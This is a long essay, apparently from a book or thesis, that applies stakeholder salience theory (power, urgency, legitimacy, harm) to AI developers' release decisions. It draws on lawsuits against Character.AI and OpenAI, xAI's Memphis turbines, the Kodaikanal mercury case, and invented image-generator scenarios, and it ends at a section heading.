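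Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy weakens guardianship that relies on damages, because the threat of damages does little to deter a company that has no money left. Families with unpaid claims may also have to wait alongside other creditors. But a bankruptcy court has to approve what the company sells. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale that would include users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and that the sale would include user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needed the court's approval.

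State governments have since become guardians on a larger scale. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

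Here too, a family sued first. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company launched parental controls the following month. The states sued nine months or more after that. They can demand things a family usually cannot, such as changes for every young user in the state, and they do not need a bereaved parent willing to spend years in court. The states' suits are too recent to show whether they will lead to further changes in ChatGPT.

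### The neighbours of xAI's turbines

xAI trains Grok at a data centre in south-west Memphis, close to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. The company opened the site in 2024 before the local utility could supply enough electricity, and it brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. These give off nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity acting with local groups, asked the Shelby County Health Department to act on turbines running without air permits. The department at first held that temporary turbines did not need a permit for their first year. xAI applied for one in January 2025. That spring the law centre photographed 35 turbines from the air, and in June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. On 2 July the department granted a permit for 15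 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By then xAI had begun to remove some of the others.

The neighbours waited about 11 months for their official guardian to act, and it then licensed a smaller version of what they had objected to. People living near a data centre might not choose a county that stands to gain tax revenue from it as their guardian. When xAI expanded, it put more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator.

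The dispute did not change Grok itself. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, while its permit application was pending, and Grok 4 a week after the permit. The neighbours' claim was about how the company powers its computers. They had not asked for changes to either model, and their claim would have been the same if xAI had trained Grok there and never released it. Decisions about release and power are connected, since a popular release creates demand for more computing. But a release team that consulted the residents only about content filters would have missed what they wanted, and a health department has no say over when a model launches.

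### When nobody comes, or somebody comes late

A dependent party without a guardian can wait for many years, as an older case from India illustrates. In March 2001 Greenpeace and a local environmental group revealed that Unilever's Indian subsidiary had dumped glass containing mercury at a scrapyard in Kodaikanal, a hill town where it made thermometers. Protests closed the factory. The state pollution board ordered the company to stop work there and cut off its water and electricity.

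A guardian took up the factory's pollution at once, but not the workers' health. Former employees asked the High Court for compensation in February 2006, and the case was still unresolved nine years later. On 30 July 2015 the musician Sofia Ashraf released a rap video about the poisoning. It had more than a million views within a week, and Unilever's chief executive was soon responding to it on Twitter. In March 2016 the company agreed to make payments to 591 former workers or members of their families on "humanitarian considerations". The workers accepted this as a full settlement and agreed to withdraw their petition.

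People still dispute Unilever's legal liability, and the video may not have been the only cause of the settlement. But if humanitarian considerations justified payments in 2016, they also did in 2006, when the workers were asking for the same thing. The difference by 2016 was the risk to Unilever's reputation. Baba and Raufflet (2017), in *Challenging Stakeholder Salience*, criticise salience theory for being largely static, short-term and centred on the firm, and Kodaikanal shows why that matters. A manager who scored the workers in any year from 2006 to 2014 would have found legitimacy and urgency without power, and might have concluded each time that their claims could wait.

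The subcontracted staff who look at violent images for an AI developer's safety filter may never have a song made about them, and they could wait just as long, especially if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Marginalized Stakeholder Theory*, argues that firms and management scholars attend mainly to powerful parties, such as governments, international bodies and vocal charities, and that marginalised people get attention only for short periods. Chowdhury also warns that guardians, the third parties who speak for marginalised people, can make it harder for those people to speak for themselves, so firms should deal with them directly and seek their consent from the outset. This is a fair worry about Character.AI, where parents, attorneys general and the company decided what would happen to teenage users. Some of those teenagers may have wanted a safer chatbot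 instead of none. Children can give only limited consent, but a company can still ask them what they want.

People without power can sometimes acquire it. Chowdhury cites the Treatment Action Campaign in South Africa, in which people with HIV and local activists challenged 39 drug companies over the price of patented medicines. The companies changed their prices, though Chowdhury adds that they did not engage with the campaign until they faced a substantial loss of profit. The campaign therefore succeeded by acquiring utilitarian power, as the salience model would predict. It is harder to see how strangers whose photographs have passed through an image generator could acquire such power.

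### Does lacking power strengthen a claim?

In the salience model, a party without power scores lower. One could argue for the opposite rule, that the developer owes more to people who cannot make it consider their claims.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical Risk for AI*, distinguish three roles that people can have in a risk: deciding to take it, benefiting from it, and being exposed to it. A climber alone on a mountain has all three roles. When a feature edits photographs of real people, the developer decides and benefits, while a woman in one of the photographs is exposed. Because the harm falls on her, the developer has less reason to be careful.

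Dependence of this kind can turn into domination. Douglas and colleagues adopt Maheshwari and Nyholm's definition, in which one party dominates another by imposing a risk on it if the second party depends on the first, has less power, and cannot limit or control what the first does. The decision-maker's power is then arbitrary, meaning that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside.

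Self-driving taxis show that a person can depend on a company without being dominated by it. A passenger depends completely on the company that wrote the driving software, but she chose to get in and the company is accountable to her. A cyclist on the same road made no such choice. Her only way to stop the company from running its cars there is to campaign to change the law, and the company can run them as it likes within the traffic rules. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the company dominates the cyclist but not the passenger.

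By the same reasoning, the woman in the picture has a complaint on the day the image generator launches, before anyone has used it on her. Paying users run risks too, but they signed up and can leave. The woman lacks control over the release decision, so the developer should accept limits that it cannot waive, answer to someone outside the company, or give people like her a hearing before release, as some formal assessments do. If the developer only gave her claim more weight in a private meeting, she would be as dependent on it as before.

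Douglas and colleagues think a developer's own ethical responsibilities can also keep dependence from becoming domination. This seems right only where somebody can hold the developer to those responsibilities. A company that protects strangers out of kindness can stop when a rival launches a racier product, and the strangers will have no say in that decision either. If this is right, relying on the managers' values instead of a guardian leaves people dominated even when the managers behave well.

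Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers another argument, based on duties to particular people. Goodin thought we owe more to our children, patients and friends than to strangers because they are especially vulnerable to what we do, not because we took on these duties voluntarily, as is usually said. If one person's interests depend heavily on another's choices, the second person has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with that dependence.

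Suppose the developer has one member of staff free to trace and remove copies of a picture, and the television presenter and the school cook will each suffer the same harm, *h*, if hers stays up. Let *q* be the chance that a woman can get her picture taken down without the developer's help. If the developer does nothing for her, her expected harm is (1 − *q*)*h*. The presenter has lawyers and a manager, so her *q* might be 0.6, while the cook's might be 0.1. With these invented figures, the expected harm without the developer's help is 0.4*h* for the presenter and 0.9*h* for the cook. The developer should therefore help the cook first, even if it gives no extra weight to harm suffered by people with less power.

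The extra weight would not affect the decision to switch off the photo-editing feature, because both women want it off. It matters more when claims conflict. Customers who enjoy the feature can find another photo editor, but the people in the pictures cannot get protection from this developer's product by going to a different company.

One objection is that powerlessness alone doesn't show that someone has been wronged. The developer might ban a man for making sexual pictures of his former partner. He has no influence over the company, had no say in its rules, and badly wants his account back. If lacking power added a point to a claim, as having power does in the 1997 model, his claim would gain a point because the company can easily ignore him.

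The score for a claim should multiply its merit, *m*, by the claimant's vulnerability to the developer's decision, *v*, instead of adding them. With *m* + *v*, the banned man's vulnerability raises his score even if his claim has no merit. With *m* × *v*, his score is zero when *m* is zero, and the cook scores higher than the presenter because their claims are equally good and the cook is more vulnerable. Vulnerability then affects how much a good claim matters without turning a bad claim into a good one. Somebody still has to judge *m*.

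The domination argument needs a similar limit, since almost everyone faces risks that other people decide on. A company that bans sexual pictures of real people does not dominate the banned man merely because he dislikes the rule, if the rule is published and he can appeal. If the company banned people in secret and never gave reasons, he would have a legitimate complaint. The company should then explain the ban and hear his appeal, but he would still have no claim to get the feature back.

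## Urgency: how pressing a claim is before and after release

The man whom the developer banned for making sexual pictures of his former partner writes to the company every day and finds each day's wait intolerable. His claim is urgent under Mitchell and colleagues' 1997 model, because both of its conditions for urgency depend on the claimant's view. The conditions are time sensitivity, or how unacceptable the claimant finds the delay, and criticality, or how important the claimant considers the claim or the relationship with the firm.

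The paper gives several reasons why a relationship might be critical to someone. She may own something that would lose its value outside the relationship, like a small firm that has built its only product on one developer's AI model. She may be attached to it, as some families are to shares they have held for generations, however badly the shares perform. She may expect the firm to keep providing something valuable, such as wages. Or she may have something at risk. Only the last reason comes close to harm, and even then criticality in the paper's model depends on how important she considers what she could lose.

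A claim can therefore be urgent without having merit, which partly supports the view in *Stakeholder Salience Revisited* (2011) that urgency does not identify stakeholders. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) gives a milder example than the banned man: a researcher with a paper deadline who studies software that predicts reoffending. The researcher probably has high urgency but no power over the system or legitimate claim on it. The paper adds that such stakeholders should not take priority over those with legitimacy or power, which turns a prediction about how managers set priorities into advice to them. The advice does no harm here, but it would if the managers had wrongly dismissed a legitimate claim.

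### People who do not know they have a claim

The 1997 paper's example of the unsuspecting neighbours of a nuclear plant fits its definition of urgency badly, because people who do not know that anything is wrong do not find the operator's delay unacceptable. To call their claim urgent, we have to ask what they would find unacceptable if they knew what the operator knows.

A developer should read urgency in this second way, but this is harder for a release than for a power plant. The plant's operator knows where the neighbours live and can contact them, but before an image generator launches, nobody knows whose photographs people will feed into it. The operator can also watch the reactor's temperature rise, while the developer can only guess how much misuse to expect.

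The school cook therefore cannot write to the company before the launch, when it could meet her claim by leaving out one feature. By the time she writes, the company has to take the feature away from customers who have paid for it, help her find copies of the picture, and perhaps deal with her lawyer.

The company may also be less ready to listen by then. Miller (2022), in *Stakeholder-accountability model for artificial intelligence projects*, notes that many effects of a project appear months or years after it ends, and that its formal obligations to outsiders may end when its agreements end. The engineers who built the photo editor may be working on the next model when the first complaints arrive. Mendes, in a master's thesis that builds on Miller's work, lists the "passive" stakeholders in an AI project, the people who are affected by it but lack the power or opportunity to influence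 it. They include the people whose data the system uses, the people it makes decisions about, its end users and workers.

### Loudness, deadlines and gravity

When a manager calls a claim urgent, she may mean that someone is pressing it loudly, that the company must act soon if its action is to help, or that the harm is grave. A claim can be urgent in one of these senses but not the others, as three invented cases from the image generator's first month illustrate.

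| Case | How loudly people press the claim | How soon the developer must act | How grave the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil makes a sexual picture of a classmate and sends it round the school | One email from a teacher | Within hours, before more pupils save copies | Very grave, for one girl |
| Illustrators begin to lose commissions to the generator | An open letter, then little for months | Before training for some remedies, at any time for others | Slight at first, but serious for anyone who loses a living |
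| An update changes the default style of the pictures | 40,000 complaints in two days | No real deadline, since the old style can return next month | Slight |

A team that set its priorities by the messages it received would address the default style first. It could still do so under the 1997 definition, because customers who sincerely hate the new style and cannot bear to wait have an urgent claim. The girl's claim is urgent too, but the definition does not separately account for her harm being far worse.

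Whatever the evidence on jobs turns out to be, the urgency of the illustrators' claim is less obvious because their loss builds slowly. But the developer can most easily leave their work out of the training data before it trains the model. By the time enough illustrators have lost enough commissions to start a campaign, that option has become expensive or impossible. The developer may therefore have to act early even on a slow harm, because the deadline depends on when the useful remedies run out.

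Separating these meanings matters even more if the analysis leaves out legitimacy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studies AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the data, models and computing behind an AI product. It concentrates on power and urgency because these networks are new and lack settled ways of establishing whose claims are legitimate. This is reasonable for explaining who is likely to get a remedy. But a release team that copied this approach would have trouble distinguishing the girl's claim from that of any one of the 40,000 customers, since both claims are urgent and neither claimant has power.

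### Why published weights bring the deadline forward

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Prevention reduces the harm before it occurs, recourse halts it, repair corrects it, and reparation compensates for it. How a system is released affects which of these the developer can still offer.

A developer that hosts the image generator can stop the harm by switching off the photo editor. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer reliably do so, because it can release a safer version but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone use the new one. The people in the pictures may still get help from the police or from the website where a picture appears.

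Suppose there is a 10% chance that the generator's filter has a flaw, and that the flaw would let people make sexual pictures of 20 new victims a day. With a hosted release, the company notices after ten days and switches the feature off. The expected number of victims is

0.1 × 20 × 10 = 20.

With published weights, people might go on using the flawed version for two years, and the expected number is

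0.1 × 20 × 730 = 1,460.

The flaw and its probability are the same in both cases. If three more weeks of testing would find the flaw, that testing is worth 73 times as much to potential victims when the developer is about to publish the weights. The figures are invented, and in practice the number of victims would vary from day to day. Still, the claims of people who might appear in such pictures are most pressing just before the developer publishes the weights, when none of them has complained yet.

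Hosting does not make a release fully reversible, because switching off a feature leaves its earlier outputs in circulation. xAI's restrictions on Grok's image editing in January 2026, for example, could not undo the sexualised images of women that Grok had already posted. Hopkins and colleagues add that one AI system's outputs increasingly become another's inputs or training data, and that outputs are difficult to trace to a unique source. They also find that AI supply chains lack the modular parts and backups needed to isolate and correct a failure. A developer that shuts down its model may therefore break products that other companies have built on it, as well as cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong.

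Permanence can also be an advantage. A clinic that has downloaded a model does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it or a government will order it offline, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. And if people can already download an equally capable image generator with no filter, many of the 1,460 victims would suffer anyway, so the developer should count only the additional harm its release causes. Companies can abuse this argument, since each can point to another's model. A developer that makes it should at least name the other model and show that people could use that model just as easily for the same purpose.

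### Harm as a fourth attribute

One way to repair the salience model is to add harm as a separate factor. Gloria Miller did this in another 2022 paper, *Stakeholder roles in artificial intelligence projects*. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea in a proposal for involving the Indian public in decisions about AI. It defines harm as how far a project could damage a stakeholder's interests. Miller's list, as summarised there, includes death, bodily and psychological harm, surveillance, the loss of privacy, money or a job, and damage to trust, reputation or the environment.

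Jauhar and colleagues' main example is software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit further crimes. They cite a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a tool used by US courts, was much more likely to wrongly label black people as high risk. They say that such a tool can directly harm prisoners awaiting trial and that these prisoners have an urgent claim, so groups able to represent them should take part in decisions about it. Judicial officers count as stakeholders because of their legitimate authority, and so do experts who can testify to whether the predictions are valid. Politicians and government officials have power, and may also speak for marginalised groups.

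Jauhar and colleagues treat a party with two or more attributes as important. They assign the prisoners two, urgency and harm. If harm were not counted as an attribute, the prisoners would have only urgency, like the lone picketer in the 1997 paper, although most people would say that a prisoner also has a legitimate claim to a fair assessment.

For a developer, the extended model makes the biggest difference before release. It adds *d*, which is 1 if managers think the system could harm a party and 0 if they do not, to the other attributes, giving *p* + *l* + *u* + *d*. A woman who might end up in a sexual picture, but has never heard of the image generator, has no power and is not pressing any claim. If the managers recognise her claim as legitimate, the 1997 model gives her 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, and the extended model gives her 2, because the extra point does not depend on her knowing or doing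 anything.

After release, the cook's score rises from 2 to 3, equal to that of a regulator that has power, legitimacy and urgency but suffers no harm. The television presenter's score rises from 3 to 4, so her fame still puts her ahead of the cook.

A yes-or-no score for harm also works poorly for the change of style. The 40,000 customers have lost something they liked, and some trust the company less, so on a generous reading of Miller's list each gets the same point for harm as the schoolgirl. Scoring harm by degree would help, but the extended model would still partly count one fact twice, because a grave harm usually makes a claim critical to the person who suffers it. The developer could avoid this by using urgency only for the deadline and harm only for the gravity.

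Jauhar and colleagues admit that their classifications are subjective, but think this is unlikely to matter as long as everyone relevant is included. That is fair when the task is to decide whom to invite, but less reassuring when two of those people want opposite things and the developer has to choose between them.

Jauhar and colleagues' advice on when to involve people may be more useful than the score. They would ordinarily put urgency first, expertise second and power last, because a team that hears an urgent point too late may be unable to change course. Non-experts would take part mostly at the start, when the team decides what to build, and at the end, with specialists handling the technical work in between. But an outsider with an urgent point should be heard at any stage, for example when engineers are preparing the data, since bias can enter then. A powerful party with an urgent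 claim should get priority because of its urgency, not its power, though Jauhar and colleagues doubt that this will happen in practice. In the image generator example, the company would talk to people already harmed by similar tools before deciding whether to build a photo editor.

### Ranking harms instead of claimants

Another approach is to rank the harms instead of the claimants. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a proposed assurance process for AI projects, partly takes this approach. It keeps the term "stakeholder salience" but has teams identify whose rights a system may affect, who is most likely to feel its effects, and whose influence is limited. Teams therefore need to know which parties lack power, whereas the 1997 model would give those parties a lower score.

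The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, according to Shift, an organisation that helps companies apply them. The Principles set a standard of conduct for companies but are not a binding treaty. Under them, a company judges the severity of its effects on human rights by their scale (gravity), scope (reach) and irremediable character (permanence). If it cannot address every effect at once, it should begin with those that are most severe "or where delayed response would make them irremediable".

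Under that rule, a claim's priority depends on its gravity and its deadline, not on how loudly it is made. The schoolgirl's picture would come first on both counts. The illustrators would come next if their losses threatened their livelihoods, and the default style would come last, if it involved anyone's human rights at all. BSR's *Practitioner Guidance Human Rights Based AI Governance* likewise tells companies to prioritise the effects of AI by their severity to people.

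The Principles also help with people who do not yet know they are at risk. A company should begin its assessment as early as possible and repeat it before major decisions, including a product launch. It should consult the people it might affect directly, allowing for language and other barriers, and give special attention to groups at heightened risk. If it cannot reach them, it should consult credible substitutes, such as independent experts and human rights defenders. The developer of an image generator cannot interview its future victims, but it could ask the staff of a helpline for victims of image abuse how quickly such pictures spread and what helped. These substitutes can misjudge what victims want, as guardians can, so the developer should keep asking once it knows who the victims are.

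In the Principles, power appears as "leverage", which is the company's own power to change the behaviour of someone else who is causing harm. Suppose an app maker uses the developer's hosted image generator to sell "undressed" pictures of strangers. The developer should use whatever leverage it has over the app maker, look for more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. If the developer has published the weights, the app maker can run the model without the developer, though a licence might preserve some leverage if the developer can find the app maker and is willing to go to court.

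Compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention. Money cannot erase a picture, and a United Nations report on how states and businesses buy and deploy AI warns that the existing ways of getting a remedy are "struggling to keep up".

### Uncertain forecasts

To score harms or rank their severity, a developer has to judge effects that have not happened yet. Suppose the release team has time to fix only one of two flaws. The first will certainly harm 50 people. The second would harm 10,000 people just as badly, but only if someone finds a way around the filter. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, the expected number of victims is 100, and the team should fix the second flaw. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 10, and the team should fix the first. Few release teams could tell which of those probabilities is right, so most would not know which flaw to fix.

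To rank claims, a team needs some estimate of probability, however rough, and it should be open about how easily the ranking could change. Ranking by severity alone avoids the estimate, and the Principles' rule for setting priorities does not mention likelihood, but a team that took the rule literally could spend all its time on the worst harm anyone had imagined.

Uncertainty is therefore a reason to choose a release the developer can reverse. With a small hosted release, the team can monitor whether people find the trick and act if they do. Before publishing weights, it has to settle the question by testing or accept that it is putting other people's interests at risk.

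Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If the system finds tumours that doctors miss, some patients may die during a six-month delay, and no later release will help them. The Guiding Principles rank only the harm that a company's activities cause, so the developer has to weigh that harm against the good a release would do separately.

### Many small harms against a few grave ones

The Principles list both scale and scope but give no formula for combining them. The obvious one multiplies the gravity of a harm by the number of people who suffer it. Suppose a strict filter would prevent 100 sexual pictures of real people, each with a gravity of 1,000, but would wrongly refuse harmless requests from 2 million customers, each refusal with a gravity of 0.1. The pictures total 100,000 and the refusals 200,000, so by this formula the developer should leave the filter off.

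Many people would reject that conclusion even if they accepted the numbers. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and his rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thought they should free him however many people were watching. No single viewer could reasonably object to losing 15 minutes of football to spare him that pain, and a larger audience does not make the objection stronger.

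The same reasoning supports the filter, but it does not show that numbers never matter. An illustrator who loses her livelihood has a much stronger complaint than a customer who has to reword a request. If 10,000 illustrators faced that loss, their number would seem to matter when the developer compared their claims with one person's graver injury. A sensible rule might add up serious harms when comparing them with one another but not let trivial harms outweigh them, though the developer would still have to decide which harms count as serious.

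The Guiding Principles soften the conflict by ranking harms only to decide which the company should address first; it should still address the smaller ones. This works for a hosted system, where the team can fix the photo editor this week and reduce the filter's mistaken refusals next month. But when the weights will be published, the developer can't postpone a remedy that has to be in the model by launch day. It should therefore make a separate list of the harms it will be unable to reduce afterwards and work through it before launch, even if some of them are less severe than problems it can fix later.

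## Legitimacy: by whose standard a claim counts

A developer may know how soon it must act on a claim but not whether it should. The man it banned for making sexual pictures may want his account back as badly as the schoolgirl wants her picture removed. The 1997 model distinguishes their claims by legitimacy. Mitchell and colleagues adopted Suchman's definition of legitimacy, though they called it imprecise.

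*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what someone does is desirable or fitting within "some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". The word "some" leaves open whose system counts. A team of engineers, a parliament and a village may each have their own, so a claim that seems obvious to one may seem outrageous to another.

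Besides pragmatic and moral legitimacy, Suchman described cognitive legitimacy, which a party has when people understand it easily or take it for granted. People at a release meeting take it for granted that the main investor should have a say. But a woman who complains about an AI-generated photograph may have to explain her complaint several times, especially if the company's complaint form offers only "billing", "bugs" and "copyright".

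All three kinds depend on what people think, so *Beyond Black and White* (Gombert and Ruehle, 2024) classes Suchman's definition as descriptive. It contrasts this with normative legitimacy, which depends on whether good reasons support something, whatever anyone believes. The paper is about initiatives in which companies, charities and public bodies regulate an issue together, but the distinction applies equally to claims on a developer. A survey can measure descriptive legitimacy, which is the perceived legitimacy of the 1997 model, but it cannot establish normative legitimacy, which corresponds to moral legitimacy.

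Gombert and Ruehle looked at 20 of the most-cited articles on these initiatives and found several that mixed the two senses without explaining how they were related. They worry that firms will work on looking legitimate instead of putting things right. A release team could make the same mistake by treating the public's willingness to accept its photo editor as proof that the editor wronged nobody.

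### A stranger with a deadline

Suppose a stranger spends a weekend probing the image generator, in breach of its terms of use, and finds a phrase that gets sexual requests past the filter. On Monday he writes to the company, saying he will publish the phrase unless it switches off the photo editor by Wednesday.

Managers who call him illegitimate might be judging any of four things.

| What they judge | The stranger's case |
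|---|---|
| The claimant | Nobody asked him to speak for the people in the pictures |
| His relationship with the company | He is a user who has broken its terms |
| The claim | The company should switch off a feature that people can use to make sexual pictures of strangers |
| The means | He threatens to give the trick to everyone, which would hurt the people he wants to protect |

The answer also varies with the standard. The managers may see extortion. The law may be unclear, because countries differ on whether probing a service without permission is a crime. It may also give him no right to have the feature switched off. Other security researchers might approve of the probing but not the deadline, since many allow a company around 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Morally, his threat is hard to defend, but his claim is strong, because the company would have the same reason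 to switch the editor off if one of its own engineers had found the phrase.

The stranger has power and urgency. He scores 2 and is a dangerous stakeholder if the managers judge the legitimacy of his means, but scores 3 and is a definitive stakeholder if they judge that of his claim. The 1997 paper does not settle which they should judge. It introduces legitimacy as a property of a stakeholder's relationship with the firm, but Suchman's definition concerns actions, and elsewhere the paper discusses whether claims are legitimate. Mitchell and colleagues knew that a claim and a relationship can differ in legitimacy. They remark that Clarkson's definition of stakeholders as risk-bearers seems to pick out people with legitimate claims, whether or not their relationship to the firm is legitimate.

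For a release decision, it seems right to judge the claim rather than the person making it, as Neville, Bell and Whitwell proposed. The company can deal with the stranger's conduct separately. It could switch off the editor on Monday afternoon and report him to the police on Tuesday.

### The African National Congress and its two audiences

The 1997 paper's example of the African National Congress (ANC) shows that a claim's legitimacy depends heavily on who judges it. South Africa's rulers rejected the ANC's claim that white minority rule should end, while a world audience came to accept it.

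The paper's account makes it hard to separate the ANC's claim from the means it used, because the ANC gives up coercion at about the time that opinion abroad shifts in its favour. The dates help a little, since the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, overriding President Reagan's veto, but the ANC did not suspend its armed struggle until August 1990. Many people abroad had therefore accepted the claim while the ANC was still fighting for it, though some of them condemned the fighting. Margaret Thatcher, who said she opposed apartheid, called the ANC a "typical terrorist organisation" in 1987.

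A manager at a foreign company in Johannesburg in 1960 would have heard from the government, the courts and most of his acquaintances that the ANC's demands were improper. If he had agreed, the salience model would have described him accurately, but he would still have been wrong, because apartheid was unjust before foreign investors noticed it. Perceived legitimacy lagged behind moral legitimacy by decades, and in some places by even longer. US immigration law treated the ANC as a terrorist organisation until 2008, nine years after Nelson Mandela stepped down as president.

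To say there was a lag is to assume that moral standards are more than what a society accepts. Otherwise, the manager was right by the standards of white South Africa and wrong by those of the wider world, and neither standard was more correct. Few people who opposed apartheid would accept that the ruling order was only outnumbered and not mistaken.

### Why recognition comes late

With a new technology, a lag can come from unfamiliarity, as with the complaint form, or from a lack of resources. Chowdhury, Kourula and Siltaoja note in *Power of Paradox* that writers on business and society often ignore grassroots organisations with limited resources. The paper describes how these groups gain legitimacy over time by making themselves understood, by moral argument and by appealing to other people's interests.

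A group with a press officer and a lawyer will get through all of this work sooner. A release team that removes power from its scoring may therefore still be counting some of it as legitimacy. If the television presenter's complaint seems more proper to the managers than the school cook's, they should check whether this is only because the presenter's came on a law firm's letterhead.

A group's shared perception can also differ from what its members privately think. Thaler et al. (2026) place *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* in a line of research that treats legitimacy as a perception formed from individual and collective judgements. Suppose each of the eight people on a release team thinks the cook's claim is sound but believes the other seven find it eccentric. Nobody raises the claim, so the team gives it low priority even though every member accepts it. Asking each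 of them to write down a view before the meeting would be an easy way to discover this.

Recognition can also last too long. Gombert and Ruehle quote Suchman as observing that an organisation may stray far from society's norms and stay legitimate because nobody notices. A release team might see a firm that had supplied training photographs for ten years as a respectable partner, even if the firm had copied many of the photographs from private albums.

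Discussion with outsiders may shorten these lags. Reinecke et al., in *Moral multiplexity*, describe how an organisation and its audiences can work out moral legitimacy through dialogue, because a multinational company faces contradictory legal and moral expectations. This suits a developer whose product reaches a hundred countries on the same day. But it seems better to treat dialogue as evidence about moral legitimacy than as its source. White South Africans could have discussed the vote respectfully among themselves for years and still agreed to deny it to everyone else. The people whom an image generator will harm next year are also missing from the dialogue.

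Gombert and Ruehle concede that the moral standard depends on a choice of principle, such as utilitarian calculation, Kant's categorical imperative or John Rawls's difference principle. Two careful people who start from different principles may reach different verdicts on the same claim. They can at least examine each other's reasons, which they could not do if legitimacy depended only on how many people approved.

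### Phillips on what a company owes and to whom

The management scholar Robert Phillips tried to define what makes a stakeholder legitimate without relying on managers' perceptions. His *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003) distinguishes normative stakeholders, to whom the organisation has a direct moral obligation, from derivative ones, who can help or harm the organisation. A derivative stakeholder matters only because its actions could affect the normative stakeholders.

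Phillips (2004), in *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, bases the direct obligation on fairness, because an organisation that voluntarily accepts the benefits of other people's cooperation owes them something in return. These people usually include financiers, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Competitors, campaign groups and the media are typically derivative. A developer might respond to a hostile newspaper to keep serving its customers, but it need not count the newspaper's wish for a good story as a reason for or against a release.

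Normative stakeholders take moral precedence, although managers may not spend most of their time on them. Phillips compares this to someone who spends more waking hours at work than at home and still puts the family first. But a person who moves from one work crisis to the next and never gets home may be confused about what comes first, and so may a developer that spends every month on its critics in the press and never gets to its own users.

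This clearly improves on adding up attributes, because power no longer counts in a claim's favor, but managers still have a reason to watch powerful parties.

But the woman in the picture fits neither category. The developer has accepted nothing from her, so it owes her nothing under the principle of fairness, and she has too little power to affect its normative stakeholders. Phillips thinks the company must still follow society's ordinary rules in how it treats her, because running an organisation adds to everyday obligations and doesn't remove them. Her claim therefore rests on the obligations that everyone has to other people. A release team that listed only the people in Phillips's two categories would leave her out.

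Phillips also thinks that a group's say in decisions, and its share of what the organisation produces, should grow with its contribution. That may be a fair way to divide profits. It works badly for risks, because people who contribute nothing to an image generator, and never wanted it, may suffer the worst of the harm. (It is much less clear whether a developer has accepted a benefit from people whose work it used for training without asking.)

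### What a developer loses if it leaves legitimacy out

Hopkins and colleagues set legitimacy aside because AI supply chains have no settled way of establishing it. That is a good reason to doubt any report of what society accepts, but it has much less bearing on moral legitimacy, because a claim can be justified before a court or custom recognizes it. They also don't avoid the question entirely, since they identify stakeholders partly by the claims a party can "reasonably" (their emphasis) make on others, and someone has to judge what is reasonable.

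Leaving out legitimacy and keeping only power and urgency reduces the eight combinations to 2² = 4, each containing two classes that the 1997 model kept apart.

| Power | Urgency | Classes that merge | Parties the developer could no longer tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Definitive and dangerous | A regulator with a deadline; a hacker who threatens to publish stolen weights |
| Yes | No | Dominant and dormant | The cloud company that backs the developer; a celebrity with no interest in it |
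| No | Yes | Dependent and demanding | The woman in the picture; the man whom the developer banned for making such pictures |
| No | No | Discretionary and non-stakeholder | A school with free access; a potter whom the model does not touch |

Parties without power lose most from this. The regulator still gets the top score but now shares it with the hacker. The woman drops to the same level as the man who made the picture. A woman who might appear in a picture after launch, and who has not heard of the generator, had only legitimacy, so her score falls from 1 to 0 and she drops off the list.

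The figure of four depends on treating legitimacy as all or nothing. Siraz et al. (2022), in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, observe that most scholars have done so. If legitimacy comes in degrees, the loss is greater, because any two parties with equal power and urgency then look the same, however much their claims differ in merit.

Hopkins and colleagues describe a problem with voice identification at banks that shows why a remedy needs a judgement about legitimacy. A criminal clones a customer's voice and uses it to contact the bank more often than the customer does. Over time, the bank's system may learn to accept the cloned voice as genuine and treat the customer's own voice as fake.

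All four responses to harm in their typology apply here. The bank could have prevented the fraud by not relying on voices alone. For recourse, it can freeze the account to stop the theft. To repair the damage, it has to restore the customer's access and remove the clone's recordings from the data the system learns from. Reparation would mean paying back the money.

When the bank freezes the account, it locks out both the customer and the thief. Both want to get back in today, and neither has any power over the company that made the voice system. Their claims are equal in power and urgency, so the bank's reason for returning the account only to the customer is that the other claimant is a thief. Laws against fraud are much older than AI, so some claims come with a settled standard even in a new supply chain.

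### A prison owner, a distant legislator and a defendant

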